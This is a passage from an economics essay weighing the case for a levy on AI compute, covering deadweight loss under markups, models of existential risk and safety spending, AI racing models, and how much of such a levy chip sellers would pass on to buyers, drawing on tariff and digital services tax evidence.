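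If half the price of all compute is markup, each dollar of lost sales wastes about 50 cents. This adds about 2.9 billion dollars to the 29 million, a large cost for a levy that raises 7 billion. Markups matter so much because high prices already exclude buyers who would have paid more than the cost of production, and the levy excludes more of them.

| Elasticity of supply | Fall in compute sold | Loss if compute sells at cost | Added loss if half the price is markup |
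|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 6 million dollars | 0.6 billion dollars |
| 5 | 0.83% | 29 million dollars | 2.9 billion dollars |

With markups, lowering the rate does little to reduce the loss per dollar raised, because the loss is roughly proportional to the rate. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise 0.7 billion dollars and lose about 0.3 billion. In the bottom row, the cost stays at around 42 cents per dollar raised, however low the rate. The warning that the loss grows with the square of the rate is correct for a tax that starts from efficient prices, but it understates the cost of a small levy on chips with high markups.

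The assumption that markups make up half the price is a rough one. Nvidia's and TSMC's gross margins are higher, but the 700 billion dollars also pays for buildings, power equipment and cooling, which probably sell closer to cost. The resources that leave the chip industry may also go into products that have markups. If markups make up a tenth of the price of those products, the 2.9 billion dollars' worth of labour and materials released would produce goods worth about 3.2 billion, and the net loss would be 2.6 billion. The estimated fall in sales is based on the rule for competitive markets, and a company that sets its own price may respond differently.

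Chips count toward GDP at their market prices, so GDP would fall by about the same 2.9 billion dollars. That is about a hundredth of 1 percent of US GDP, which is roughly 30 trillion dollars a year. This estimate leaves out any effect on later growth.

A consumption tax that raised the same 7 billion dollars would also have a cost, because existing taxes on work have a similar effect to markups. If taxes already take 30 percent of what an extra hour of work produces, and people work 0.3 percent less when their real pay falls by 1 percent, the cost would be about 0.9 billion. A compute levy would also raise consumer prices and discourage some work, so part of this cost would be added to the levy's 2.9 billion. With markups this high, Diamond and Mirrlees's preference for taxing consumption looks sound even though the chip industry doesn't meet their assumption of competition.

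### Benefits that the buyer does not pay for

Albrecht suggests that the best tax on compute may be negative, meaning a subsidy. One reason is learning by doing, in which producers find cheaper methods as they make more of something. If those lessons spread to other companies, each chip sold benefits people outside the sale. Albrecht doubts that this applies to chips, because Nvidia may keep most of what it learns and so already count the benefit when it decides how much to produce.

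His other reason is that compute may be a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity. Such a technology spreads through many industries, keeps improving, and leads its users to invent things its makers never planned. In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described why the makers and users of such a technology both invest less than would be best for everyone. A chip maker, for example, earns nothing from most of the inventions its chips make possible, and a company that finds a new use for chips earns nothing from the improvements its orders help pay for.

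This fits AI better than learning by doing, but nobody knows how large the benefit is. If each dollar of compute brought 10 cents of benefit to outsiders, losing 5.8 billion dollars of sales would cost a further 0.6 billion. Albrecht makes the argument only to show that the case for a tax is not obvious. He does not recommend a subsidy, because he thinks governments could not set it well. He is generally wary of claims about outside effects, because people can assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone and then choose a tax to match.

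### When other taxes are near their limit

Peter McCluskey replied to Albrecht in July 2026 on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He accepts that a compute tax has significant deadweight costs, but says Albrecht is asking which taxes are best in normal times, while he has in mind a sudden loss of jobs to AI that cuts tax revenue, raises welfare spending and could push the government into a debt crisis. He wants a temporary compute tax, and only after a 30 percent VAT, a 2 percent tax on land value and a 35 percent corporate tax, which he expects would still leave a gap of a trillion dollars. He argues that black markets, the solvency of banks and tax evasion keep those other taxes from going higher.

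This argument is consistent with the theory. Diamond and Mirrlees assume that the government can set any tax on consumer goods that it needs, but the government McCluskey describes cannot, because buyers would turn to the black market. However, the compute tax may raise too little for his purpose. Michel cites an optimistic scenario of 1.4 trillion dollars of AI spending in the next year. Raising a trillion from that would take a rate of about 70 percent even if companies didn't cut back, and at that rate they would cut back heavily.

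McCluskey's emergency and Michel's complaint about the small tax base have little to do with safety research. A levy of 0.02 percent on 700 billion dollars would nearly cover a year's pay for the whole field at its 2022 size, about 160 million dollars. Every government has enough room in its other taxes to raise 160 million dollars, or even 7 billion.

### What the safety argument denies

Wanting to fund safety research is therefore not enough to justify taxing compute in particular. Supporters of the tax also have to reject the condition that production does no uncompensated harm to consumers. If companies that train and run powerful models put outsiders at risk and pay nothing for it, the price of compute is too low. The insurer that switches to clerks at 101 dollars may then be making the right choice, because the extra 50 cents spent on labour avoids some risk that its compute bill did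 not include.

Korinek and Lockwood say in their first footnote that they study taxes for raising revenue and do not analyse taxes that correct the harms of AI, including existential risk. Under standard tax theory, as they summarise it, governments should tax activities that harm others. Anyone who cites the steel comparison against a safety levy is therefore applying it to a question that Korinek and Lockwood did not analyse.

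The harm also has to come from the compute that the levy taxes. If the danger lies at the frontier, a flat levy would reduce useful work elsewhere, such as the insurer's claims checks and a hospital's image analysis, for little gain in safety. The harm has to be large enough, too. When markups make up half the price, each dollar of compute would have to impose more than about 50 cents of expected harm on other people before using less of it was a gain in itself.

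## The view that the safety gained is worth the output lost

Supporters of a safety levy think each dollar of compute causes far more than 50 cents of expected harm. A company that builds a dangerous AI system keeps the profits if all goes well, but if the system causes a catastrophe, nearly all of the loss falls on other people. Economists call this an external harm. A company that ignores it builds too much and takes too little care, so lowering the risk may be worth giving up some output.

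Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* with one AI developer and many households. The developer weighs what it can charge for a system against the harm it will suffer itself. A government acting for everyone would also count the harm to each household. Both would release a system when the danger is low and hold it back when the danger is extreme. In between, the developer releases systems that do more harm than good.

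Suppose a company expects to earn 50 billion dollars from a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States. US agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars when they write safety rules. If the company weighs only the lives of its 100,000 owners and employees, it counts an expected loss of 100 million dollars and releases the system. The expected loss to the country's 340 million people is 340 billion dollars.

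*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from a much larger danger, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. The expected loss of American lives is then valued at 34 trillion dollars, or 3.4 trillion a year, which is nearly 5 dollars for every dollar of the 700 billion spent on compute. Even a risk of 0.1 percent would come to about 49 cents per dollar. But these figures assume that 1 percent less compute means 1 percent less risk. If the danger doesn't fall when companies buy less compute, a large external harm is no reason to tax compute.

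### What a lower risk of death is worth

Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much a society should spend to make it less dangerous. His benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by staying away from work and shops, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of them. He accepts that the comparison has many limits.

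If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. US GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, but people can reasonably value this reduction in risk at more than a year's income because it protects decades of life. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person.

That would be a sensible budget only if it removed the whole risk. In the baseline version of the model, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP removes half of that half. If G is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then:

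risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^G

Spending one year's worth of GDP on safety lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625 percent. The best budget is the one at which people value the last dollar of consumption they give up as much as the safety it buys. Jones finds that the best budgets are very large. The dollar figures in the table are the same shares applied to a GDP of $30 trillion.

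| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 4.7 trillion |
| Risk starts at 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 2.5 trillion |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 1.8 trillion |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 2.2 trillion |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 8.9 trillion |

Because nobody knows the true values, he also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the initial risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

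These results conflict with the paper's own numbers. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each American about 134,000 dollars. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars a life. The cause appears to be the formula in the March 2025 version, which counts the risk removed by ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. When both cover the same period, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, some spending is optimal in about 15 percent of runs, down from 67 percent.

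The argument works if the risk is higher, because the value of the first dollar spent rises in proportion to the risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent, and a budget of 1 percent of GDP is the right amount at about 2.6 percent. At 5 percent, the first dollar buys about $2.10 worth of safety. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Counting one future generation also makes spending worthwhile, even at a risk of 1 percent. His conclusion that society should spend at least 1 percent of GDP therefore makes sense for someone who shares those researchers' estimates, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and counts only people alive today.

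Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly conclude from a separate model that the world spends far too little on safety. They compare futures in which AI brings abundance with futures in which it takes control and people die out. They find that a government acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction even when it is unlikely, and might prefer not to build such AI at all if it could not remove the risk.

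### Raising 300 billion dollars from compute

One percent of US GDP is about 300 billion dollars a year, or 43 percent of the 700 billion spent on compute. The earlier arithmetic assumed that a levy would hardly change spending on compute, but that assumption doesn't hold for a levy this large.

If the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers spend 700 billion dollars whatever the price. For the treasury to receive 300 billion of that and sellers 400 billion, the levy must be 75 percent of what sellers receive. If the elasticity of supply is 5, the amount of compute sold falls by about 37 percent. The deadweight loss is about 76 billion dollars if compute sells at cost. If half the price is markup, lost profits add roughly 130 billion. The two losses total about 0.7 percent of GDP, on top of the 1 percent spent on safety.

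If the elasticity of demand is 2, no rate raises enough. Revenue peaks at around 220 billion dollars, with a levy of about 140 percent. Above that rate, the loss of sales outweighs the increase in the levy. These figures assume that elasticities stay constant as prices double, which nobody has tested. But the average in Jones's simulations, 8 percent of GDP, is 2.4 trillion dollars, more than three times the levy's whole base. A government that believed that figure would have to raise most of the money from income or consumption taxes.

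The revenue from a compute levy does not have to cover all the safety spending, though. In the Covid comparison, the "spending" was economic activity that people gave up, and the model treats any sacrifice of consumption that lowers the risk in the same way. If using less AI also lowers the risk, the output lost to the levy counts as safety spending too.

### Two separate effects

A compute levy could lower the risk by making compute more expensive, or by paying for research that would not otherwise happen. Faivre and Cen likewise distinguish between discouraging harm and raising public money. A tax meant to discourage harm is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, and its ideal rate equals the harm that one more unit does to third parties.

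It helps to consider a compute levy's effect on how much compute companies use separately from the effect of the safety research it funds. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which studies job losses rather than catastrophes, models a tax on each task that companies automate. In the model, companies have the same incentive to automate however the revenue is spent. Likewise, an AI company has the same reason to cut back on compute whether the levy pays for safety research or for roads.

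The two aims also call for different rates. If risk did rise in proportion to compute, the 1 percent risk would justify a Pigouvian levy of several hundred percent, while a research budget of 7 billion dollars needs a levy of only 1 percent. *The AI Layoff Trap* gives some support for the lower rate, because even a badly aimed corrective tax brings a gain at first, when it prevents the most harmful purchases. A small levy on chips, however, brings a gain only if the external harm exceeds the markup.

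### When dearer compute makes AI safer

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model companies racing to develop a dangerous technology. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the companies' total performance, and the winner gets a fixed prize. If a disaster happens, no company gets the prize and every company suffers a loss.

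Performance depends on the compute that a company devotes to it:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

Safety is measured by the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so 9 means 9 to 1. It grows with safety compute, but it can fall as performance rises, because more powerful systems may be harder to make safe:

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

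safety = constant × (safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

Suppose a higher price leads a company to cut both uses of compute to a fraction c of what they were. Safety is then multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Because c is less than 1, safety rises only if the exponent is negative, which means:

θ > α / β

If θ is below α / β, a higher price makes a disaster more likely. The company slows its work on performance, but it also cuts its safety work, and the safety cut has the larger effect on risk.

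For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and more expensive compute leads a company with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster to buy 20 percent less of it. Its risk falls to about 9.5 percent if θ is 1.5 and rises to about 10.5 percent if θ is 0.5.

This derivation assumes that companies keep dividing their compute in the same proportions. Jensen and colleagues also let companies choose those proportions, solve the model numerically for many sets of values, and find that the same condition holds when the companies are identical. They describe this as a robust pattern rather than a proof. Their introduction states the condition backwards, but their formal claim agrees with the derivation.

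It is not clear which case describes real AI companies. There is good evidence that performance grows with compute roughly as the model assumes, but much less evidence about safety. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which would suggest that cheap compute is good for safety. But harmless answers from a chatbot are a weak guide to the safety of a system that could cause a catastrophe. The parameter θ could be negative where customers insist on safety, as they might with self-driving cars. Supporters of the levy have to believe that AI quickly gets harder to control as it becomes more capable. Many safety researchers do believe this, but the model takes it as an input and does not test it.

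Whether a levy raises or lowers the risk matters even when the levy is small. In the earlier case, a 1 percent levy cuts compute by 0.83 percent. If the risk over ten years is 1 percent, the same made-up exponents and a θ of 1.5 lower it by about 0.002 percentage points. That prevents 7,000 expected American deaths, worth 70 billion dollars, or 7 billion a year, which exceeds the 2.9 billion a year lost to markups. With a θ of 0.5, the levy raises the risk, adding expected deaths worth about 7 billion dollars a year to the loss from markups.

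A levy on new chips costs a newcomer more than an established rival, which gives the rival a small advantage. In the model, when θ is low, a small advantage for the stronger company can reduce safety, because the weaker company cuts corners to keep up. When θ is high, the advantage takes pressure off the leader, who can then take more care. An advantage so large that nobody else can compete makes the leader very safe, but only because the prize is fixed and the leader gains nothing from going faster once it is sure to win. The model also does not let companies join or leave the race.

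Slowing AI down could also cause deaths. In slides from July 2025, Jones recalls his earlier work on how much extinction risk people would accept in exchange for economic growth of 10 percent a year. In that work, people as risk-averse as economists usually assume would accept 2 percent or less, but around 25 percent if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases. Someone who expects such cures soon will see the delay from more expensive compute as a loss of life.

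### A research fund that racing companies pay into

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a way to fund safety research without a government. A voluntary body would arrange deals in which rival AI companies share compute, data or designs. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

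The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which companies rush to launch even though they all expect to lose money. Suppose two companies each have a system ready that costs 10 billion dollars to launch. The market is worth 30 billion, and the first to launch takes 80 percent of it. Each launch has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each company 100 billion.

- A company that launches first expects 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10.8 billion.
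- A company that lets its rival go first expects 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 100 = −15.2 billion.

Both companies would be better off if neither launched, but each prefers to launch before the other does. The cost of a disaster doesn't deter them, because each bears it no matter who launches first. Tan calls the range of market values where this happens the Suicide Region. With these numbers, the region disappears once research raises the chance of a safe launch to about 97 percent, because companies then race only when launching is worth it.

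Deals between rivals would normally increase the danger, because companies that share resources launch sooner. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the expected harm from that speed-up. Kapelko argues that companies would still join because finding a suitable partner and agreeing terms on their own would cost more than the fee. A company that used the body to find a partner and then made the deal privately would lose access to future deals. As the fund grows, research improves safety until the Suicide Region closes. When the field starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by a factor of only about 1.4.

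The argument depends on the research improving safety without also improving capabilities. If too much of it leaks into capabilities, collecting more money brings the dangerous launch closer, and extra funding can't fix the problem. In the stricter version of the model, any leakage has this effect once the fund is large enough. Kapelko would pay only for projects whose results show little correlation with general capability, but admits that some fields have no accepted test for this, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The reply is that today's safety funders don't screen for leakage either, so the fund would do no worse. That comparison leaves out the deals, which speed up the companies whether or not the research succeeds, and charging a fee equal to the harm doesn't undo it.

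A compute levy avoids this weakness because it slows AI development rather than speeding it up. Its tax base also already exists, whereas the matchmaker would tax deals that companies rarely make. The matchmaker's advantage is that it needs no legislation. But government AI programmes could ignore it, as Kapelko acknowledges, and nobody knows how to estimate the harm that the fee is meant to match.

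### What a dollar of safety research achieves

The most damaging objection to the spending is that nobody knows how much it reduces the risk. Jones asks, among his closing questions, what evidence there is that such spending works. The figure used, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, is an assumption chosen to cover a wide range of views.

Over ten years, a 1 percent levy raises 70 billion dollars and, with high markups, costs the economy another 29 billion. If the levy improved safety only through the research it funds, that research would have to lower the risk by 0.003 percentage points to be worth the combined 99 billion. This is about one part in 340 of a starting risk of 1 percent. The baseline formula predicts a little over a quarter of that reduction.

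Supporters can reply that the formula describes sums of around a year's GDP and is a poor guide to the first few billion dollars in a small field. The early money could go to cheap, neglected work with unusually high returns or to research that achieves nothing, and no economic model can predict which. But a government can spend modestly at first and raise the budget if the results are good. This suits a 7-billion-dollar programme better than a 300-billion-dollar one, which would have to commit enormous sums before any results came in.

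Successful research would justify the spending, but not the choice to tax compute. By the earlier estimates, a consumption tax could fund the same work with less lost output. The case for taxing compute therefore has to rest on the benefits of making it more expensive, which depend on θ. Jones raises his question about a GPU tax in the last lines of his paper, after noting the "huge externalities" of what AI companies do. His model gives some support to the spending, but it does not include compute or its price, so it cannot show whether GPUs are the right thing to tax.

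### When companies think the risk is small

Companies and governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Guerreiro and colleagues find that this undermines Pigouvian taxes. A tax equal to the damage a system turns out to do works well if the developer and the government agree about the risk. But suppose the possible damage is $100 billion, and the government puts its probability at 10 percent while the developer puts it at 1 percent. The developer expects to pay $1 billion in tax, so it releases a system that will earn it $5 billion, even though the government expects $10 billion in damage.

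A tax on expected damage, due before release, avoids this problem, but the government can set it correctly only if it knows what the developer believes. The tax has to be higher for an optimistic developer, which worries less about its own losses and expects more from testing the system on the public. Developers would therefore pretend to be worried to pay less. For this reason, Guerreiro and colleagues prefer direct regulation, in which the government either allows full release or limits the developer to a small test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. They see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary test of this sort.

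Much of this objection doesn't apply to a compute levy. A company pays the levy when it buys compute, even if it assumes that nothing will go wrong. The levy also avoids two problems with taxes on actual damage: a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show that when the law caps what developers owe, taxes on actual damage fail even if everyone agrees about the risk, while charges before release do better.

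Two companies that buy the same amount of compute pay the same levy, even if only one of them tests carefully. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could match their regulation if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the best choice. To write such a tax, the government would need to know the best choice, so in practice the tax would be the same regulation with a fine attached. If a release can't be undone, the best policy in their model is to permit or forbid it.

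Other models give more support to taxes and liability. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards is often better than restricting them in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues respond that Gans leaves out private disagreement about the risk. A tax's effect is even harder to predict when several players act on different beliefs, as rival AI companies do. *Optimal Tax under Dispersed and Distorted Beliefs* (2025), by Yunhui Zhao and a co-author, studies problems such as risky bank lending and finds that differences in belief can reverse the usual policy advice.

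A government could make the levy depend on how companies behave. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's short summary of the racing model, calls price changes alone an unpromising way to improve safety and suggests discounts for companies that pass a safety audit. Such a discount on the levy would give an optimistic company a reason to test its systems even if it thought the tests pointless. It would also reduce the revenue for research, and with a 1 percent levy it could be worth at most 1 percent of a company's compute bill. A company that expected to win a race by skipping the audit would easily give up the discount.

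## Who pays when a few companies sell the chips

If Nvidia absorbed the whole levy, AI companies would pay the same price for compute and buy the same amount. The economy would lose no output, but the levy would not slow a dangerous race either. Critics who fear lost output and supporters who want to slow risky development both assume that buyers will pay more. In a competitive market, the side that responds less to price bears more of a levy, but this rule cannot settle whether chip buyers will pay more, because it assumes that no seller sets its own price.

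### A single seller

Suppose a single company sells a chip that costs 20,000 dollars to make, and it can sell 40 units at 60,000 dollars or 35 at 65,000. If demand is linear, nobody buys at 100,000 dollars. The company earns the most by charging the price halfway between its cost and 100,000, which is 60,000 dollars. A levy of 10,000 dollars per chip raises its cost to 30,000 and its most profitable price to 65,000, so the buyer pays half of the levy.

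Now suppose demand has a constant elasticity of 1.5, the same as the straight-line demand curve has at 60,000 dollars. The most profitable price is then always three times the cost. The seller still starts at 60,000 dollars, but the same levy raises the price to 90,000 dollars, an increase of three times the levy.

| After a levy of 10,000 dollars per chip | Straight-line demand | Constant elasticity of 1.5 |
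|---|---|---|
| Price | 65,000 | 90,000 |
| Chips sold | 35 | 22 |
| Tax revenue | 350,000 | 218,000 |
| Seller's lost profit | 375,000 | 294,000 |
| Buyers' loss, including chips they no longer buy | 188,000 | 881,000 |

On the straight line, each extra dollar on the price drives away as many buyers as the last, while fewer remain to pay it, so the seller soon stops. With constant elasticity, the number who leave shrinks as the price climbs, so the seller keeps going. Koh (2026), in *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly*, gives the general formula, which goes back to 1983:

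pass-through = 1 / (2 − κ)

Here κ measures the curvature of demand. When demand is a straight line, κ is 0 and the seller passes on half the levy. When κ is 1, the seller passes on exactly the levy. When demand has constant elasticity, κ is 1 plus 1 divided by the elasticity. In the example that is 1.67, so the price rises by three times the levy.

The two sellers in the table start with the same cost, price, profit and elasticity, so we cannot tell from Nvidia's accounts how much of a levy it would pass on. Koh cites a study using simulated data on breakfast cereals in which several models of demand produced similar elasticities and markups but very different pass-through.

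In both columns the seller and the buyers together lose more than the treasury collects. Weyl and Fabinger (2012) show in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* that a small levy reduces a monopolist's profit by the full revenue raised, and that buyers lose a further amount equal to the revenue times the pass-through. The monopolist had already chosen its most profitable price, so raising it a little brings in no extra profit to offset the levy. As in a competitive market, it makes no difference whether the seller or the buyer sends the payment to the treasury.

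Unlike a fixed charge per chip, a levy of 1 percent of the price falls partly on the seller's markup. That part acts like a profit tax and doesn't change the price that maximizes the seller's profit. Only the part that falls on cost, 200 dollars on a cost of 20,000, affects the price. If demand is linear, the buyer's price rises by 100 dollars, about a sixth of the roughly 600-dollar levy. If demand has constant elasticity, the price rises by the full 600 dollars.

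This also widens the range around the earlier estimate that a 1 percent levy would cut compute sales by 0.83 percent. If one seller supplied all compute and half the price were markup, the same levy would cut sales by 0.5 percent with straight-line demand and by 2 percent with constant elasticity.

### Two sellers with similar chips

Nvidia has rivals, including AMD and the cloud companies that design chips for their own use. *Why a Non-Discriminatory Royalty Surcharge Is Not Chip-Neutral* (Yi, 2026) models two competing chip sellers. The paper concerns Qualcomm, which makes modem chips for phones, and Yi has been an expert witness against the company. As a benchmark, the paper analyzes a government tax that is the same on every phone, whichever company's chip is inside. A fixed levy on every AI chip would have the same structure.

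Each seller in the model has a constant cost per chip and sets its price in response to the other's. Yi assumes that:

- a seller that raises its price loses customers, and its rival gains some of them but not all;
- if both raise their prices by the same amount, both lose sales;
- each seller answers a rival's price increase with a smaller one of its own.

Under these assumptions, the tax raises both prices and reduces total sales. Prices rise by less than the tax, and both sellers' margins and profits fall, if demand also meets a condition on its curvature. Each extra dollar on a seller's price must drive away at least as many buyers as the dollar before. A higher price at the rival may reduce that number, but by at most half as much as an equal increase in the seller's own price raises it. A similar limit applies to the number of customers the rival gains. Linear demand meets the condition,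 but constant-elasticity demand does not, because each extra dollar drives away fewer buyers as the price rises.

With straight-line demand, let d be the number of customers the rival gains for each one a seller loses. A seller passes on half of its own cost increase, as a monopolist would, and adds d/2 dollars for every dollar its rival adds:

pass-through = ½ + (d/2) × pass-through = 1 / (2 − d)

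The table applies this formula. The last column is arithmetic based on Yi's model, for a small levy.

| Customers the rival gains per customer lost (d) | Price increase per dollar of levy | Sellers' lost profit per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | none |

In the last row, buyers switch between sellers but never leave the market, so total sales are fixed. Yi includes this case as an exception to the assumptions above. The levy leaves output unchanged, as a land tax does, but here buyers bear all of it. The AI industry may be close to this case for a while if the largest companies are determined to buy a certain amount of compute at any price. Unchanged chip sales would then not be evidence that Nvidia was paying the levy.

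A levy on every seller also raises prices more than a levy on one seller. In an example by Koh, a company passes on half of a cost increase that it alone faces if its rival's price stays fixed, but four fifths of an increase that both face. Yi's formula gives the same four fifths when d is 0.75. At this value of d, if the levy exempted chips that cloud companies design for themselves and those companies rented them out in competition with Nvidia's, the taxed seller would raise its price by 58 cents for each dollar of levy. The untaxed seller would raise its price by 22 cents and keep the increase.

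### When the seller has no more chips

These formulas assume that a seller can make as many chips as it wants at a constant cost. Nvidia currently cannot, because its suppliers are short of memory and factory space.

Suppose the single seller with straight-line demand can obtain only 30 chips. It charges 70,000 dollars, the highest price at which it can sell them all. With a levy of 10,000 dollars per chip, it would like to sell 35 chips at 65,000 dollars, but it still has only 30. The price therefore stays at 70,000 dollars, and the seller pays the whole levy. It would sell fewer than 30 chips only if the levy were above 20,000 dollars per chip.

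The view that the levy only reduces profits depends on the seller already charging as much as buyers will pay. A seller that rations its chips, as Nvidia may be doing while it honours earlier prices, could add the levy to its prices and still sell every chip. If the levy began when Nvidia made its planned price change, the effects of the two on prices would be hard to separate.

### Companies that build on AI models

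Whatever the chip seller adds to its price becomes a cost for the next company in the chain. In an invented example where chip sellers pass on 80 percent of the levy, cloud companies pass on 90 percent of what reaches them, and AI developers pass on half, the developers' customers would pay 36 cents for each dollar of levy. Companies with large markups could pass on more than the full increase in their costs.

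Costs can also change how companies compete further down the chain. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model a market in which one company owns an AI model and two rivals build products on it, such as legal assistants for law firms. The owner charges for answering queries and for fine-tuning, or training the model further on a customer's own data. The rivals choose how much data to use, which determines the quality of their products, and then set their prices. The only compute cost in the analysis is the owner's cost of fine-tuning, which grows with the square of the amount of data.

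In this model, cheaper compute always raises the owner's profit and benefits consumers. But if compute starts out expensive, the two rivals earn less when its price falls. The owner cuts its fine-tuning fee, but this saves the rivals little because they were buying little fine-tuning. They then compete harder on quality and spend more on preparing data. Better products also attract more queries, and the owner may charge more for each one.

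The paper doesn't model a levy, but a levy on fine-tuning compute would work like a higher compute cost. The paper's result therefore implies that, above a certain level of compute costs, a levy would *raise* the profits of companies that build on AI models, because it would limit a race to improve quality that costs them more than it earns.

The paper gives no figures for this, so this example applies its equations to illustrative values. Both measures of competition are 1, the model's base quality is 0, the cost of preparing data is 0.6 and the cost of compute is 1. For each dollar raised by a 10 percent levy on fine-tuning compute, the two rivals together gain about 5 cents, the model's owner loses $1.06 and consumers lose 98 cents. The rivals also lose if compute initially costs less than about 0.8.

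The gain is therefore possible but small, and falling compute costs would eventually remove it. The model also leaves out the cost of the compute needed to answer queries. A levy on chips would raise that cost too, and the rivals would pay some of the increase through higher prices per query. This result gives a company that sells a legal assistant little reason to support a compute levy.

### What tariffs did to prices

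Tariffs are the best-measured comparison, because customs agencies record prices and taxes product by product. Several studies found that when the United States raised tariffs in 2018 and 2019, the prices importers paid, including the tariff, rose by nearly the full amount of the increase, so foreign sellers bore very little of the cost. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) summarises this evidence.

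The 2025 tariffs were much broader. The average rate rose from 2.6 to 13 percent that year, and US companies and consumers bore nearly 90 percent of the burden, according to *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. ITIF (2026), the think tank that compared a compute tax to a tax on tractors, breaks the same research down by period. US importers bore 94 percent of the tariffs in the first eight months of 2025 and 86 percent by November, so foreign sellers were absorbing a growing share.

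Amiti and colleagues followed these tariffs through to shop prices. They used monthly US import records up to February 2026, broken down by country and by more than 16,000 product codes, and compared goods whose tariffs rose a lot with goods whose tariffs rose less. Importers can avoid a tariff by switching suppliers, so the duty they pay partly reflects their own choices. The researchers therefore used the rates written in law to isolate the effect of policy. They estimate that about 90 percent of a tariff reaches the price at the border. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

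A uniform 10 percent tariff on all imports would raise the prices of consumer goods by about 2.6 percent, which they divide into three parts:

| Reason for the increase | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imported consumer goods cost more | 1.7 |
| US producers pay more for imported parts | 0.8 |
| US producers face less competition and raise their markups | 0.2 |

The increase is an average over all consumer goods, including those made in the United States, so it doesn't mean that consumers bear only 26 percent of the tariff.

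The second row is closest to a compute levy, which also taxes something that companies use to make other things. These indirect effects took nine to twelve months to reach shop prices, while import prices rose almost at once, so a levy on chips might take about a year to raise the price of AI services. The third row matches the untaxed rival in the two-seller example, which raises its price and keeps the extra money.

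An importer can also absorb part of a tariff. beSpacific's *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* quotes the US Congressional Budget Office, which expected companies to absorb 30 percent of the increase in import prices for a time and pass on 70 percent. The office still expected consumer prices to rise by the full amount of the tariffs borne at home, which could happen if sellers of untaxed goods also raised their prices.

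The 90 percent figure for tariffs at the border is a weak guide to who would pay a levy on chips. Many tariffs fall on goods that several countries make and sell at thin margins, and that foreign sellers can send to other markets. Nvidia, by contrast, has a margin of about 75 percent and sells much of its output to a few American companies. It could absorb more of a levy, although the single-seller example shows that a high margin does not guarantee that it would do so.

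### Charges on advertisers' bills

Digital services taxes fall on the revenue of large online platforms, which are also few and very profitable. The United Kingdom's rate is 2 percent, and since November 2020 Google has added a 2 percent fee to the cost of adverts shown there. Austria taxes online advertising at 5 percent, and Google adds a 5 percent fee. In Turkey, Google initially added 5 percent, when the tax was 7.5 percent.

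Even when such fees appear to pass on all or nearly all of the tax, Google may still bear it, because it sells most adverts by auction. Suppose an advertiser will pay at most 1.02 pounds for a click. If Google adds a 2 percent fee, the advertiser will bid no more than 1 pound. If every advertiser lowers its bids in this way, each pays the same total as before, and Google bears the tax by giving 2 pence of each 1.02 pounds to the government. If advertisers keep bidding as before, they bear the tax themselves.

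To find out which happened, a researcher would have to compare the total price of similar adverts, including the fee, before and after the tax and in countries with and without it. Cloud prices would need the same comparison if cloud companies add a line for the compute levy to their invoices.

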